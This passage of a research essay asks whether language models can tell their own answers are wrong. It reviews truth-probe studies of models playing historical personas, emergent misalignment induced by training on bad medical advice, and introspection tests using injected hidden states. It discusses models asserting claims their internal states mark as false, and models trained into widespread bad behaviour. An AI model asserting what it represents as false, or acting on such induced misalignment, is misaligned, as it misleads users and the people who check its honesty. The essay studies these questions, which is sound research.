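Even if the signal means only "this answer is wrong", the model could combine it with the fact that it gave the answer. Singh and colleagues mention philosophical views on which people learn about their own minds in a similar way. According to one, we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. If so, an impersonal evaluation of the answer and a record of who wrote it might be enough for the model to know that it is wrong. Singh and colleagues direct their criticism at the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own hidden states.

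One way to test whether a model is judging its own work is to look for effects that apply only to that work. If a model recognizes the line about n as its own mistake, it should become less sure of the other steps it wrote. Finding the same line in a student's proof should make it less sure of the student's other steps, but not of its own.

### Whose belief a probe reads

Role-play makes it harder to say whose judgement a probe detects. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they collected false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on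 the same topics that the person would have rejected.

They induced the personas with prompts, biographical examples or training. For comparison, they used models with emergent misalignment, which means that training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, had made them behave badly much more widely. They then applied truth probes, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. They also had the models assert false claims and tested whether they stood by them when challenged and reasoned from them later. The results for Llama were:

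| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a longer procedure | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the persona figures concern beliefs of the character's era, while the 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

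After training on the 300 answers, Llama identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but the character's false beliefs moved only slightly towards "true". A probe can therefore mark a sentence as false while the model asserts it, because the model is playing a part rather than making a mistake or lying. Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, seems to have changed the representation of truth itself, so the gap between what the model represents and what it says may be smaller.

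When Llama, playing Darwin, says that the aether exists, "the model's belief" could refer to what its hidden states represent as true, to Darwin's belief, or to the belief of the assistant it usually plays. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a proposal that models always select a persona that suits the context, which would make the assistant a character too. Suppose the hidden states represent our proof step as false, but the assistant is a character who accepts it. The probe's score is then consistent with saying either that the model misreports its belief or that it accurately voices a character who is wrong.

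Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that separates the false claims a persona would accept from those it would reject. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so hidden states can represent a character's opinion separately from truth, as Chinchilla's did with Alice's opinion of a film review.

They use "belief" as a shorthand and warn that their probes may instead track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. Their figures give some support to this warning. The personas' false beliefs scored 0.43 after training on the 300 answers, which implies a score of about 0.38 before training. Claims like the one about the aether therefore already scored well above ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because many old texts assert them. The probe does detect something relevant to behaviour, since the persona models stood by high-scoring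 claims more often than low-scoring ones, but the correlation was only 0.21.

The statements the probes tested were also in the user's part of the conversation, not the model's. Moving them to the model's part did not change the results much. That suggests the signal means "this sentence is false" rather than "my answer is wrong", since a signal of the second kind should depend on whether the model made the statement.

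### Access to internal states

A model might also learn that it is wrong by observing its own internal states. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for this ability in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They gave the models questions along with a false claim, as in "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" (The right answer is Paris.) While a model reasoned, they copied its hidden states into a separate run of the same model, which turned them into text. They then checked whether the text named Paris or London. They call the share of states that yield an answer that answer's belief dominance.

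False claims of this kind reduced the right answer's typical lead from 0.45 to −0.35 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.21 in Llama. Strengthening the losing answer in the hidden states moved the output scores towards it in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, so these states influence what the model answers.

To test whether the models could monitor the states, the researchers showed them 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been, without explaining the labels. The models then labelled new questions, where guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 percent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 percent. On puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma did slightly worse and Llama was near chance.

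Singh and colleagues showed that success on the factual questions doesn't require access to the model's own states. They trained simple classifiers on the input representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers scored 48 to 57 percent, as well as the models or better. But they had up to 450 training examples, compared with 30 for the models, so the result doesn't prove that the models relied on the names.

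Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran a test that kept the text fixed. While Gemma read the question, they added a hidden state that encoded the false answer. Gemma then rated that answer's dominance as high for 47 percent of factual questions, up from 17 percent. The model's labels therefore respond to its internal state. But adding a representation of London might work much like mentioning London more often, and the model could then be labelling the question it seems to be reading. The labels also concern how prominent an answer is, not whether it is right, so a model could correctly report that London dominates its hidden states without any sign that London is wrong.

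In another test of self-observation, researchers add a direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's hidden states and ask whether it detects an "injected thought". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced this test with Anthropic's Claude models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At its best layer, Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in 32 percent of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 13 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't reliably tell what it is.

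Even when a model reports an injected thought, it may not be introspecting. With an injection at one layer, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. When Singh and colleagues used ordinary text to push four open models towards a concept, the models often mistook this for an injection. The researchers infer that the models respond to unusual states in general. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internally caused change still counts as introspective access, as long as the report depends on the change and the change doesn't simply translate into the answer.

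Even if we accept that reply, sensitivity to unusual states is a poor guide to correctness. An injection disturbs the model's normal processing, but an ordinary mistake doesn't have to, as Cheang and colleagues' associated errors suggest. A signal that tracks unusual states might therefore miss the mistake in the line about n and flag a correct step that is unusual for the model.
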